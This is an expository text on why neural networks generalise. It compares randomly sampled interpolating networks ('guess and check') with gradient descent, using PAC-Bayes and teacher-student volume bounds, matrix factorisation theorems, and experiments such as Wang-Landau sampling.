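Teney and colleagues repeated an earlier guess-and-check experiment and found that the networks still generalised when squared loss replaced cross-entropy, but not when the sine-wave network replaced the fully connected one. They conclude that the way weights map to functions matters for generalisation, and that calling this a property of the loss landscape is slightly misleading.

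Simplicity bias can also hurt generalisation. In one task the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on their sum modulo M. A ReLU network learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it fitted the training data perfectly and failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once the researchers had tuned a multiplier that biased the networks towards more complex functions. Taking a sum modulo 4 is easy to describe, so a function with a short description can still be one that ReLU networks rarely compute.

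### Learning a target by guess and check

Let p be the probability that a network drawn from the prior computes the target, meaning that it labels every possible input correctly. Such a network fits every training set, so guess and check stops when it draws one, if it has not stopped earlier. The first such network appears after 1/p draws on average. Since the draws do not depend on the training data, we can imagine listing them beforehand. Guess and check then picks its answer from about 1/p candidates.

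A candidate with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that any of the 1/p candidates has such an error rate and still fits is therefore at most about (1/p)e^(−εn). This is small once ε exceeds ln(1/p)/n by a modest amount, so the error rate of a random interpolating solution is, with high probability, at most about

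ln(1/p)/n.

If p = 2^−100 and there are 10,000 training examples, ln(1/p) is 69.3 and the bound is about 0.7%. The length of the list is random, so Buzaglo and colleagues use a crude upper limit that holds with high probability. This loosens the bound only slightly, because multiplying the length by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm. Their version adds 3 ln(2/δ) to ln(1/p), where δ is the allowed probability of failure, which raises the bound to 0.8% at 95% confidence. It holds for a single random interpolating solution, whereas the PAC-Bayes theorem gives the same rate for the average over such solutions.

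The bound does not depend on the number of weights. The guarantee is the same for a network with a billion weights as for one with a thousand if both have the same chance p of computing the target. Each halving of p requires 69 more examples to guarantee an error rate of 1%.

Nobody could run the procedure in this example, because a probability of 2^−100 means about 10^30 draws on average, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion draws per second. Researchers can use guess and check only with a few dozen training examples. The theorem is still useful because it describes the typical interpolating solution, even when guess and check can't find one.

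### How rare the bad solutions are

Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the share of bad solutions among all those that fit a given training set, weighted by the prior. For all but a fraction δ of training sets, the share with an error rate of ε or more is less than δ, where

δ = 2 exp(−(εn − ln(1/p))/6).

With p = 2^−100 and 10,000 examples, the share of fitting networks with an error rate of at least 1% is below 1.2%, and the share with at least 2% is below one in a billion. A random draw from the fitting networks would therefore almost never return a poor solution, although such solutions exist.

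Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney had reached a similar conclusion for a simpler model in *Good classifiers are abundant in the interpolating regime* (2021), proving that a large proportion of interpolating classifiers generalise well. Buzaglo and colleagues describe the model as linear, while Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi describe it as a two-layer ReLU network in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025). Both descriptions fit a two-layer ReLU network whose first layer is random and fixed, because its output is linear in the remaining weights.

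### Narrow teachers and wide students

Using the bound requires a lower limit on p. Buzaglo and colleagues derive one by assuming that a small network, the teacher, could have produced the labels. They count how many weight settings of a larger network, the student, compute the same function. In their main result, each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, just as a computer stores numbers with a limited number of bits, and the prior gives all these values the same probability.

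For example, take a teacher with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons and one output, and a student whose hidden layers have 1,000 neurons. The student computes the teacher's function if its weights meet these conditions:

- In the first hidden layer, ten neurons copy the teacher's weights and biases, which fixes 210 weights.
- In the second, ten neurons copy the teacher's and ignore the 990 extra neurons below them. Each has 1,001 weights to fix, so this fixes 10,010.
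- The output neuron copies the teacher's output neuron and ignores the 990 extra neurons in the second hidden layer, which fixes another 1,001.

This comes to 11,221 weights. The student's other 1,011,780 weights can take any value because they belong to neurons that never affect the output. If each weight has 16 possible values, p is at least 16^−11,221, and an error rate of 1% takes about 3.1 million examples.

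The count drops if each neuron also has a multiplier that can switch it off, as in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity. Setting an extra neuron's multiplier and bias to zero is then enough, so its outgoing weights don't all need to be zero. The table compares the two students with the teacher and with a count of every weight in the student. It leaves out the confidence term.

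| Network | Weights that count | Examples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher on its own | 331 | 92,000 |
| Student with a multiplier for each neuron | 4,312 | 1.2 million |
| Plain student | 11,221 | 3.1 million |
| Plain student, counting every weight | 1,023,001 | 280 million |

The student needs about a hundredth of the data that its size would suggest, but still far more than the teacher. The guarantee also gets worse as the student grows, and in this example doubling the plain student's width roughly doubles the number of examples the guarantee requires.

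### Continuous weights

If weights can be any real number, the probability that a student exactly copies a teacher is zero, so counting exact copies no longer works. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) uses approximate copies instead, for ReLU networks whose weights lie between −M and M. Each copied weight may vary within a small interval around the teacher's value. The extra neurons get biases close to −M and tiny weights on their connections from the copied neurons. Their total input is therefore negative, so they output zero and their outgoing weights can take any value. The resulting set of students has positive volume.

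Suppose that the teacher has d layers of width w and the student has D layers of width W. Madhow and Wang prove that the probability of a wrong output on a new input, meaning one that misses the target by more than a set tolerance, is at most of order

wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, compared with about ten million weights in the student. The factor d arises because small changes to the weights can grow exponentially as they pass through the layers. The intervals must then shrink exponentially with depth, which adds a term proportional to d to the logarithm of the volume.

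The target does not have to be a small network if a small network approximates it closely. For a target with two bounded derivatives and ten inputs, their result implies that the average error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/11), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. Halving the error could therefore take about 2,000 times as much data, so the guarantee for general smooth functions is weak.

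### Wrong labels

Noise limits every argument based on the prior probability of the labels. If one in ten yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, recording which ones are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per example. No prior can then give a typical set of n noisy labels a probability much above 2^(−0.47n). Substituting this value for p gives a bound of about 0.33 however many examples there are, although the best possible error rate on such data is 0.10.

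For noisy data, researchers therefore try to prove that fitting the noise does only limited harm. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* proves this for binary classification, but according to Madhow and Wang, the proof covers only networks with binary weights.

Madhow and Wang allow an adversary to change m of the n labels by a bounded amount. They add to the teacher a part that produces a narrow spike at each wrong label and is zero at every other training point. The teacher and the spikes together form a fairly small network that fits all the labels, so the volume argument applies to it. The random solution need not contain such spikes, since they serve only to show that enough weights fit the data. The probability of a wrong output, compared with the true function, is at most of order

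W(wD + m)d/n,

again up to logarithmic factors.

If the number of wrong labels stays fixed while n grows, the bound goes to zero. If a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least of order W, the student's width, times that fraction. For a student of width 1,000 with 1% of the labels wrong, this is 10, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. Madhow and Wang add that their result for a constant fraction holds at particular sample sizes and that the guarantee eventually worsens like log n.

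### When the error is exactly zero

Under stricter conditions, a random interpolating solution makes no errors at all. Yoshida and colleagues study regression, in which labels are real numbers, with noiseless data and a student that can compute the target. Let D be the number of dimensions of the student's weight space, and let T be the dimension of the set of weights that compute the target exactly. They prove that

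D − T + 1

training examples are enough for almost every interpolating solution to be exactly right on every input.

The proof builds on the dimension count behind Cooper's theorem, in which each example removes one dimension from the set of weights that fit the data. Weights that compute the target fit every example, so new examples never rule them out. Each new example does remove a dimension from the set of other weights that fit. After D − T + 1 examples, these wrong solutions form a set of lower dimension than the right ones, so a random draw from the fitting weights has probability zero of landing on a wrong solution.

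The network f(x) = a·w·x has two weights and a one-dimensional curve of correct settings, so the theorem guarantees zero error after two examples, though one is enough in this case. For deep linear networks, the guarantee requires one more example than the teacher has weights, however large the student is. For nonlinear networks of the same depth as the teacher, the number of examples required still grows with the student's width. It is 11,222 for the teacher and plain student in the table, whereas the counting argument requires 3.1 million for an error rate of 1%. The theorem requires fewer because a noiseless real number constrains the weights far more than a yes-or-no label does.

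The theorem requires activations that a power series can represent, such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. A ReLU network can match the target over a whole region of inputs and differ elsewhere, so a new example in that region doesn't reduce the dimension of the set of fitting weights. The theorem also requires an exact fit. Yoshida and colleagues prove that weights very close to a perfect fit have a small but usually nonzero error. When they ran guess and check on linear networks until the training loss was below 0.01, test losses became low at about the predicted number of examples but did not reach zero.

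### Whether real targets are probable enough

These theorems assume a small teacher or a large p, and the evidence that real tasks meet this condition is indirect. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability that random weights reproduce the two-class labels of 10,000 images. They approximated the random network by a Gaussian process, a random function whose outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. They then used the probability in a PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate.

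| Images | Convolutional: test error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds rank the datasets in the right order and, like the real errors, rise when some of the labels are randomised. The bound for the convolutional network implies that random weights reproduce the MNIST labels with a probability of about 10^−620. If all labellings of 10,000 images were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10^−3,010. Random weights reproduce the CIFAR-10 labels with a probability of about 10^−2,900, which is why the bound guarantees accuracy barely better than chance.

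The test errors in the table come from trained networks, while the bound applies to randomly sampled networks that fit the training data. Comparing them therefore assumes that training finds these networks in roughly the same proportions as sampling from the prior would. The bound also uses the probability of fitting the training labels, which is higher than the probability p of computing the target on all inputs, so the table does not show that p is large.

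Buzaglo and colleagues ask how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the real error of image classifiers on ImageNet. For ResNet-18, with an error rate of 30% and weights stored in two bits, the teacher would have an eighth of the channels and about 241,000 weights. For ResNet-50, with an error rate of 25%, the teacher would have a twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 weights.

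They do not know whether such teachers exist, and note that standard training might fail to find a small network even if one does. But the assumption is strong, because the teacher must label every image correctly, and no network of any size has reached zero test error even on MNIST. Their theorem extends to a teacher that makes some errors, but the number of examples needed then grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which is about a hundred times as many at ε = 0.01.

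### Dependence on the parameterisation

The prior over functions depends on how the network uses its weights. In the example with random programs, short programs are likely because any bits can follow the end marker. If we instead draw uniformly from the programs of up to 1,000 bits that end with the marker, this redundancy disappears. Almost all the draws are then long programs, so guess and check needs as many examples as the size of the student suggests.

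Depth also changes the prior. Buzaglo and colleagues sampled interpolating solutions of diagonal linear networks with Gaussian weights, for a target with a single nonzero coefficient. Networks with two or three layers generalised hardly better than a one-layer network, but much deeper ones did substantially better. Gradient descent from small initial weights already favours sparse solutions in two-layer networks, so in this family of models its preference clearly differs from the prior's.

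The bounds may grow with width for the same reason, or only because of the method of proof, since an upper bound can grow when the error does not. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, call it an open question whether the volume hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks, and study it in matrix factorisation.

### Volume as an explanation

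Valle Pérez and colleagues object that differences in volume do not explain good generalisation unless we also know why the volumes differ. Saying that good solutions fill more of the weight space nearly restates that a random search would find them. They argue that simplicity bias explains the difference. Simple functions tend to have more weight settings that compute them than complex functions do, and good solutions have large volumes because real targets are simple.

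Researchers can measure a function's complexity by compressing its outputs, without knowing its volume, so this account is not circular. Its weak point is the link between complexity and volume. Sums modulo four have a short description but are hard for ReLU networks to learn, and no general measure of simplicity yet predicts which targets a given architecture favours. The narrow-teacher theorems avoid this problem by defining a simple function as one that a small network of the same kind can compute. However, it is hard to know whether such a network exists for a given dataset, which makes the theorems less general.

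The theorems also place almost no constraint on gradient descent. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that a training method can generalise badly only if it has a substantial chance of landing in the tiny set of bad solutions. In a network with a million weights, a small bias in each weight could be enough for that. If training made the weights of the network with 512 hidden neurons typically 10% larger than the prior does, but otherwise just as random, a typical trained setting would be about 10^5,000 times as probable under training as under the prior. A bias of that size could outweigh any of the volume ratios above, in favour of either good or bad solutions.

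## Gradient descent against random selection in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues showed that in matrix factorisation, the error of random interpolating solutions found by guess and check rises as the network gets wider, and not just the upper bound on that error. They proved that in a wide enough factorisation, guess and check generalises no better than a single random draw made without using the training data. Gradient descent from small starting weights succeeds on the same problem. Guess and check does improve as the network gets deeper.

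### Matrix sensing as a learning problem

In matrix sensing, the learner recovers an unknown matrix W* from n measurements. Each measurement y_i = ⟨A_i, W*⟩ is the sum of the entries of W*, weighted by the entries of a known matrix A_i. Matrix completion is the special case where each measurement is a single entry of W*. There are fewer measurements than entries, so infinitely many matrices match them all.

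The training loss of a candidate W is the average of (⟨A_i, W⟩ − y_i)² over the measurements. The generalisation loss is the average of ⟨B_j, W − W*⟩², where the B_j are further measurement matrices, orthogonal to one another and to every A_i, that together with the A_i span all directions. For a 5 × 5 matrix, 15 measurements leave ten directions unseen. A learner can recover W* in these directions only because W* has low rank. Nine numbers determine a rank-one 5 × 5 matrix, so 15 measurements normally contain enough information to identify it.

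The network is a product of d weight matrices with an activation σ between them,

W = W_d σ(W_{d−1} σ(… σ(W_1))),

where d is the depth and the inner dimension k is the width. If σ is linear and k is at least the size of W*, extra layers and neurons change only how often random weights produce each matrix, which makes the model a clean test of the volume hypothesis.

### Wide factorisations

The width theorem assumes an antisymmetric activation, σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as a linear unit or tanh. The prior draws the weights independently, at a scale that keeps the product's typical size stable as the width k grows. A network fits the training data if its training loss is below a fixed threshold, and generalises if its generalisation loss is below another. The theorem compares the probability that a random network generalises, given that it fits the training data, with the same probability without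 that condition. The difference goes to zero as k grows, and for Gaussian priors it is at most of order 1/√k.

Two linear factors are enough to see why. With standard normal weights a and b, each entry of the product is

W_ij = (1/√k) Σ_l a_il b_lj,

a sum of k independent terms. By the central limit theorem it approaches a normal variable. Different entries are uncorrelated, so in the limit they are independent. A matrix of independent standard normal entries has no preferred direction, so the seen measurements ⟨A_i, W⟩ are also independent of the unseen ones ⟨B_j, W⟩. Discarding every draw that misses the training data leaves the distribution of the unseen measurements unchanged.

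Suppose the target is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones and the lower-right entry is missing. At width 1 the product always has rank one, so the three known entries determine that the missing entry is 1. At width k, the random fits' predictions for that entry have a mean of about 1/k and a variance of about 1. At width 100 their mean squared error is about 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Gradient descent from tiny weights finds the rank-one fit and predicts roughly 1.

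The proof relies on antisymmetry to make the entries uncorrelated. With one layer of ReLU units between the two factors, entries in the same row have a correlation of about 0.32 at any width, so the proof does not apply. That correlation is unrelated to low rank, though, so it would not obviously help guess and check recover W*.

A smaller prior does not make guess and check generalise well at large width. It pulls the predictions for unseen measurements towards zero, which at best matches always predicting zero. If instead the width stays fixed while the prior's scale shrinks, fits become so rare that nearly all of them lie close to the shortest weight vector that fits. With two linear factors, that vector gives the product with the smallest nuclear norm, which is often the low-rank target.

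### What gradient descent achieves on the same problem

*Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (2023), as restated by Alexander and colleagues, shows that gradient descent on two linear factors from a small random start comes close to the low-rank matrix that produced the measurements, if the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property. This property requires that, for every matrix of low enough rank, the sum of the squared measurements, suitably scaled, is within a small percentage of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. A nonzero matrix of such low rank therefore cannot have measurements that are all zero. Random Gaussian measurements have this property with high probability if there are enough of them, and for large matrices of low rank that can be far fewer than the number of entries.

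Gradient descent succeeds because large singular values grow faster than small ones when the initial weights are small. Without small initial weights the advantage disappears, as it does in linear regression. If a very wide factorisation starts from the same standard normal weights that guess and check draws, gradient descent changes the product W only along the measured directions, so the unseen measurements keep their random starting values. The theorems therefore establish a difference between random selection and gradient descent only when gradient descent starts from small weights.

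### Deep factorisations

Alexander and colleagues prove a result in favour of guess and check for deep factorisations. They assume that the target has rank one, the activation is linear, and the prior is normalised so that the product neither vanishes nor explodes as factors are added. A random network of depth d that fits the training data to within the threshold then fails to generalise with probability at most of order 1/d.

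A product of many Gaussian matrices is nearly always close to rank one, because each factor stretches some directions more than others and the differences compound. For 5 × 5 factors, the ratio of the second singular value to the first typically falls by about 13% per layer, reaching about a quarter after 10 layers and about a thousandth after 50.

It remains to check that the fitting networks are not the exceptions. The argument uses a simple inequality:

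P(far from rank one | fits) ≤ P(far from rank one) / P(fits).

As depth grows, the probability that a random network fits the measurements without being close to rank one goes to zero. The probability that it fits them at all does not, because a random rank-one matrix has some fixed chance of landing near a rank-one target. Almost all deep networks that fit are therefore close to rank one. If the measurements satisfy a condition like restricted isometry, any nearly rank-one matrix that agrees with the target on them must be close to the target, so these networks also generalise.

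The prior helps here because it matches the target. For a target of rank two, a very deep product would rarely come close to a fit, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the few that did.

The singular values also separate more slowly as width grows. For k × k factors with large k, the ratio of the second singular value to the first shrinks roughly like e^(−d/(2k)). Factors of width 100 need about 1,400 layers to reach the ratio that 5 × 5 factors reach in 50. For a factorisation that is both wide and deep, the ratio of depth to width probably determines which effect is stronger, but neither theorem covers that case.

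### Experiments and limits

Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, running eight trials of each experiment. As the width grew, guess and check got worse until it did no better than a single draw from the prior, while gradient descent continued to generalise. Increasing the depth improved guess and check.

The matrices had to be small because guess and check is slow. The chance that 15 independent standard normal numbers all land within 0.1 of the correct values is about 3 in 10^17, even in the easiest case, where all the correct values are zero.

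The same difficulty limits the theorems. Both hold the training threshold fixed while the width or depth grows, so neither covers networks that fit exactly. With 15 measurements, halving the permitted distance from the data makes a fit about 33,000 times rarer. Dividing an error term of order 1/√k by that probability then gives the same value only if the width k grows about a billionfold. The error terms are upper limits, so the true convergence may be much faster. Alexander and colleagues also acknowledge that the two theorems use different priors, so one cannot simply combine them.

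### Separations for linear classifiers

To their knowledge, the width theorem gives the first case in which guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent. For linear models, smaller gaps were already known or are easy to derive, such as the factor of two in linear regression when the true weights are standard normal.

Physicists found a similar gap for the perceptron, a linear classifier, trained on labels from another perceptron. When α, the number of training examples per weight, is large, *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* gives an error rate of about 0.625/α for a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the training data. The largest-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches under the logistic loss, has an error rate of about 0.5005/α, which *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) also derives. The best possible rate is about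 0.442/α. With ten examples per weight, these rates are 6.3%, 5.0% and 4.4%. Random selection is worse here by a constant factor but still learns the task as data accumulate, whereas in the wide factorisation it learns nothing about the unseen measurements.

The gap is much wider when data are scarce. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) study linear classifiers trained on noisy data with a small number α of examples per dimension. Either each class is a Gaussian cloud or a logistic model assigns the labels. They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the training data have almost the same error. This error is high, since the cosine of the angle between a typical fitting classifier and the true direction is at most proportional to α.

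For Gaussian clouds with a signal strength of 1 and one example per 100 dimensions, Chen and El Alaoui's equations give a typical cosine of about 0.008 for a random classifier that fits every example. The sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, also fits every example and has a cosine of about 0.1. With so few examples, gradient descent ends close to this sum. The random classifier does worse because it typically gets each training example right by only a small margin, so it is only weakly aligned with any of them.

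In Chen and El Alaoui's simulations with 3,000 dimensions and up to one example per dimension, gradient descent had a lower error than the typical fitting classifier at every sample size, for both kinds of data. They do not prove this advantage. For logistic data, they compare the typical classifier theoretically with a different efficient method, a convex optimisation procedure. If the classifier is allowed to misclassify training points by a large enough margin, that procedure reaches a cosine proportional to √α, far above the typical one when α is small.

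Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney concluded that good classifiers are abundant in the same Gaussian model. Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to an assumption in the earlier analysis that can hold only if the distance between the two classes grows with the dimension. At a fixed distance, good classifiers are exponentially rare among those that fit. The gap between good and typical fitting classifiers closes as the number of examples per dimension increases, because the set of fitting classifiers shrinks around the true direction. The positive theorem of Yoshida and colleagues also needs plentiful data for a wide linear factorisation. For a 5 × 5 matrix, their dimension count requires 26 measurements, one more than the number of entries.

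### When gradient descent behaves like a random draw

Gradient descent does not beat random selection in every factorised model. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) studies a network with one hidden layer that squares the output of each neuron. This is also a matrix sensing problem, since

Σ_j (w_j·x)² = ⟨xxᵀ, Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ⟩.

The teacher has random weights and a number of neurons proportional to the input dimension, so the unknown matrix does not have low rank in the sense of the earlier theorems. In experiments without noise, gradient descent from random starting weights seemed to sample the set of weights with zero training loss. The average over many starts had the lowest possible test error. If gradient descent samples this set according to the prior, a single run has about twice that error, as does guess and check.

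### From matrices to nonlinear networks

The width theorem covers some nonlinear activations, but its conclusion depends on the entries of the matrix being unrelated before training. Image classification is different because images resemble one another, and a random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, even when it is extremely wide. This is why Valle Pérez and colleagues could replace a random network with a Gaussian process and still obtain useful error bounds on MNIST. Fitting the training images therefore constrains the outputs on new ones, so guess and check should still do better than chance as the width grows.

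A weaker version of the result may hold for deep networks. A very wide random network is described by a Gaussian process whose measure of similarity between inputs does not depend on the labels. Guess and check in such a network therefore can't learn which features matter for the task, just as it can't learn that a matrix has low rank. Gradient descent can if its starting weights are small enough, but it loses this advantage in very wide networks with standard scaling.

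Pakman and colleagues provide a partial check in small convolutional networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They estimated the test accuracy of typical networks that fit up to 600 images. Doubling the width of the fully connected hidden layer raised this accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points in five of six comparisons, whereas the width theorem would suggest a fall. Adding a layer raised it in three comparisons and lowered it in three.

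## Gradient descent against random selection in experiments

Nobody can calculate the test error of a typical image-classification network that fits its training data, so researchers estimate it by experiment. They have replaced the network with a Gaussian process, drawn real networks by guess and check, and borrowed a sampling method from statistical physics. Gradient descent generalised about as well as random selection in some of these experiments, much better in others and worse in a few. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team ran gradient descent and from the size of the networks and training sets it could use.

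### Training one network a million times

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained one network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and learned from 10,000 images with squared loss. Each run started from fresh random weights and stopped as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. The researchers counted two runs as finding the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of answers.

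Guess and check could never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers estimated how often it would return each function by drawing a million functions from a Gaussian process, given the training labels. The Gaussian process describes random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide.

The two samples were very similar. On average, SGD's networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong and the randomly selected functions got 1.61% wrong. The samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each sample, and their frequencies under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because random weights favour functions that generalise well, and that the optimiser has only second-order effects.

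Those second-order effects can still matter to someone who wants a good classifier. With Adam and cross-entropy, the error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512, a difference several times larger than the one between SGD and random selection.

The infinite-width approximation may also have favoured agreement, because gradient descent on very wide networks behaves like kernel regression with fixed features. Mingard and colleagues calculated an error of 1.69% for the neural tangent kernel, between the other two errors. Networks narrow enough to learn new features might depart further from random selection. Pakman and colleagues object that the approximation does not apply directly to finite networks.

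The agreement broke down when 20% of the training images had random labels. SGD's networks got 13.4% of 50 test images wrong, compared with 5.80% for random selection, and only 24.3% of SGD's runs ended at functions that also appeared among the random draws. Mingard and colleagues argue that SGD matches random selection only if differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects where training ends, and that wrong labels shrink these differences.

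### Guess and check on up to 32 images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled real networks instead. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on 2 to 32 images to distinguish two categories from MNIST or CIFAR-10. In the method they called guess and check, they repeatedly drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network classified all the training images correctly.

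Its test accuracy was similar to SGD's and much better than a linear model's, although the same network could fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this. Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with their sine-wave network, which failed to generalise.

The result depends on which networks are compared. All the networks had perfect training accuracy, but their cross-entropy losses differed, and scaling up the weights is enough to lower that loss. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer's weights to a standard length, recalculated the loss, and compared the two methods only among networks with similar losses. In slides on the work, Chiang acknowledges that SGD would do "much much better" without this matching, because most guess-and-check solutions have higher losses.

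By this account, a typical randomly selected network that fits the training data generalised worse than a typical network trained with SGD. A low normalised loss means the network classifies its training examples by a wide margin, and gradient descent tends to widen margins under cross-entropy. Comparing networks at equal normalised loss removes this advantage and tests only whether SGD has other advantages.

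For larger training sets and more categories, Chiang and colleagues used Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time, and a random greedy search around the best solution so far. The solutions from both methods generalised about as well as those from SGD. They note that these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods are local searches, like the non-gradient methods Huang and colleagues tried, so they may share a bias with SGD.

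### Initial weights that stop SGD early

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the similar test accuracy of SGD and guess and check to SGD's starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD had an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks, SGD reached 96.3%.

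Guess and check's performance did not change, because multiplying the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the category the network picks. This also answers the objection that both methods should use the same prior, since SGD performs far better when both use the Kaiming prior.

Kaiming initialisation keeps outputs at a moderate size by giving smaller weights to neurons with more inputs. In its uniform version, the weights of a neuron with m inputs lie between −√(6/m) and √(6/m), which is about ±0.15 for the 256 inputs to LeNet's largest layer. By this formula, drawing the weights of all five layers between −1 and 1 instead makes the outputs about 1,100 times as large. A training example that would have been classified correctly by a margin of 0.1 then has a margin of 110, and its gradient under cross-entropy is scaled by only about e^(−110).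 SGD in effect stops once every training example is classified correctly, even if the decision boundary runs close to a training image. Large initial weights also delayed generalisation in the grokking experiments on MNIST.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified all 16 training images correctly, but further training raised their mean test accuracy from 82.5% to 95% and improved nearly every one. The functions that SGD reaches must therefore be rare among random fits, at least for this network and so few images.

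### How to normalise the loss

Chiang and colleagues also reported that guess and check does better in wider networks, which would mean that good solutions take up a larger share of the weight space as networks grow. Peleg and Hein argue that this finding depends on how one normalises the loss. The original method amounts to dividing a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms. (A matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

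The distance from an image to the decision boundary depends on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The Frobenius norm can overstate this rate, and more so for wide layers. For example, the k × k identity matrix leaves the length of every input unchanged, but its Frobenius norm is √k, which is 2 for four neurons and 10 for a hundred.

Peleg and Hein divided the output by its steepest slope with respect to the input at any training or test image. This is also only an estimate of the maximum slope, since the output may change faster at other inputs. Guess and check improved with width among networks with similar original loss, but got worse with width among those with similar new loss. Because the choice of normalisation reverses the conclusion, they base their main claims on average test accuracy, which needs none.

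### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of three architectures (LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet). They used pairs of categories, with up to 32 training images from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR-10. For each setting, they collected 100 networks that fit the training data by each method and averaged the results over four training sets. The MNIST versions of LeNet had between 198 and 43,746 weights.

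SGD's test accuracy rose clearly with width. Guess and check's accuracy stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement for LeNet on CIFAR-10 up to a third of the full width. The chance that a random network fits the data also stayed about the same. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore came from SGD. Alexander and colleagues proved that width harms guess and check in matrix factorisation, but it caused no visible harm here.

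Adding layers made guess and check steadily worse, while SGD got worse or stayed about level. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training images. Because the harm affects both methods, Peleg and Hein attribute it to the architecture, and they limit this claim to small training sets. But depth helps guess and check in matrix factorisation with a rank-one target.

The same experiments show that SGD does not find the best global minimum. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest networks on 400 images, the networks fitted every image and generalised well. The smaller training sets were subsets of these 400 images, so the same weights also fit the smaller sets, but SGD did not find these weights when run on the smaller sets alone.

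### Wang-Landau sampling

Nearly all the networks that guess and check draws fail to fit the training data. Wang-Landau sampling uses a guided random walk to reach the rare networks that fit. Wang and Landau introduced it in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy, and Pakman and colleagues apply it to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. At perfect training accuracy, the value of Q where g peaks is the test accuracy of the typical fitting network.

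The method starts from an estimate of g that equals 1 everywhere and repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimate of g. Otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate at the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72, and add one to the count of visits to that pair.
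4. When the visit counts are nearly equal, for example when the lowest is at least 80% of the average, reset them and replace f with √f. Stop when f is almost 1.

Step 3 makes the walk less likely to return to pairs of accuracies it has visited often. Once the estimate is accurate, the walk spends equal time at every pair, because the lower chance of accepting a move to a common pair exactly offsets the larger number of ways to get there.

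Suppose that networks become ten times rarer with each additional training image they must get right. Guess and check would then need about a million draws to find a network that gets six images right. From a network that gets one right, a small change might have a one-in-ten chance of producing a network that gets two right. The walk always accepts such a change, because it leads to a rarer kind of network, but it accepts the reverse change only one time in ten. It therefore moves up one image at a time, and the acceptance rates show how much rarer networks become with each additional image.

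### Typical networks that beat SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, applied the method to continuous weights, for which g measures a volume instead of a count. They kept every weight within ±2/√W, where W is the network's width, because the volume would otherwise be infinite. They changed one weight at a time in the smallest networks and moved all the weights at once in larger ones, as if simulating the atoms of a molecule. They compared the typical network at each level of training loss with the average of 40 to 200 SGD runs at the same level.

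| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical network compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points on two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| MNIST digits | 250 | 362 | Generally better |
| CIFAR-10 images | 2,500 | 43,604 | Better |
| Polymer properties | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

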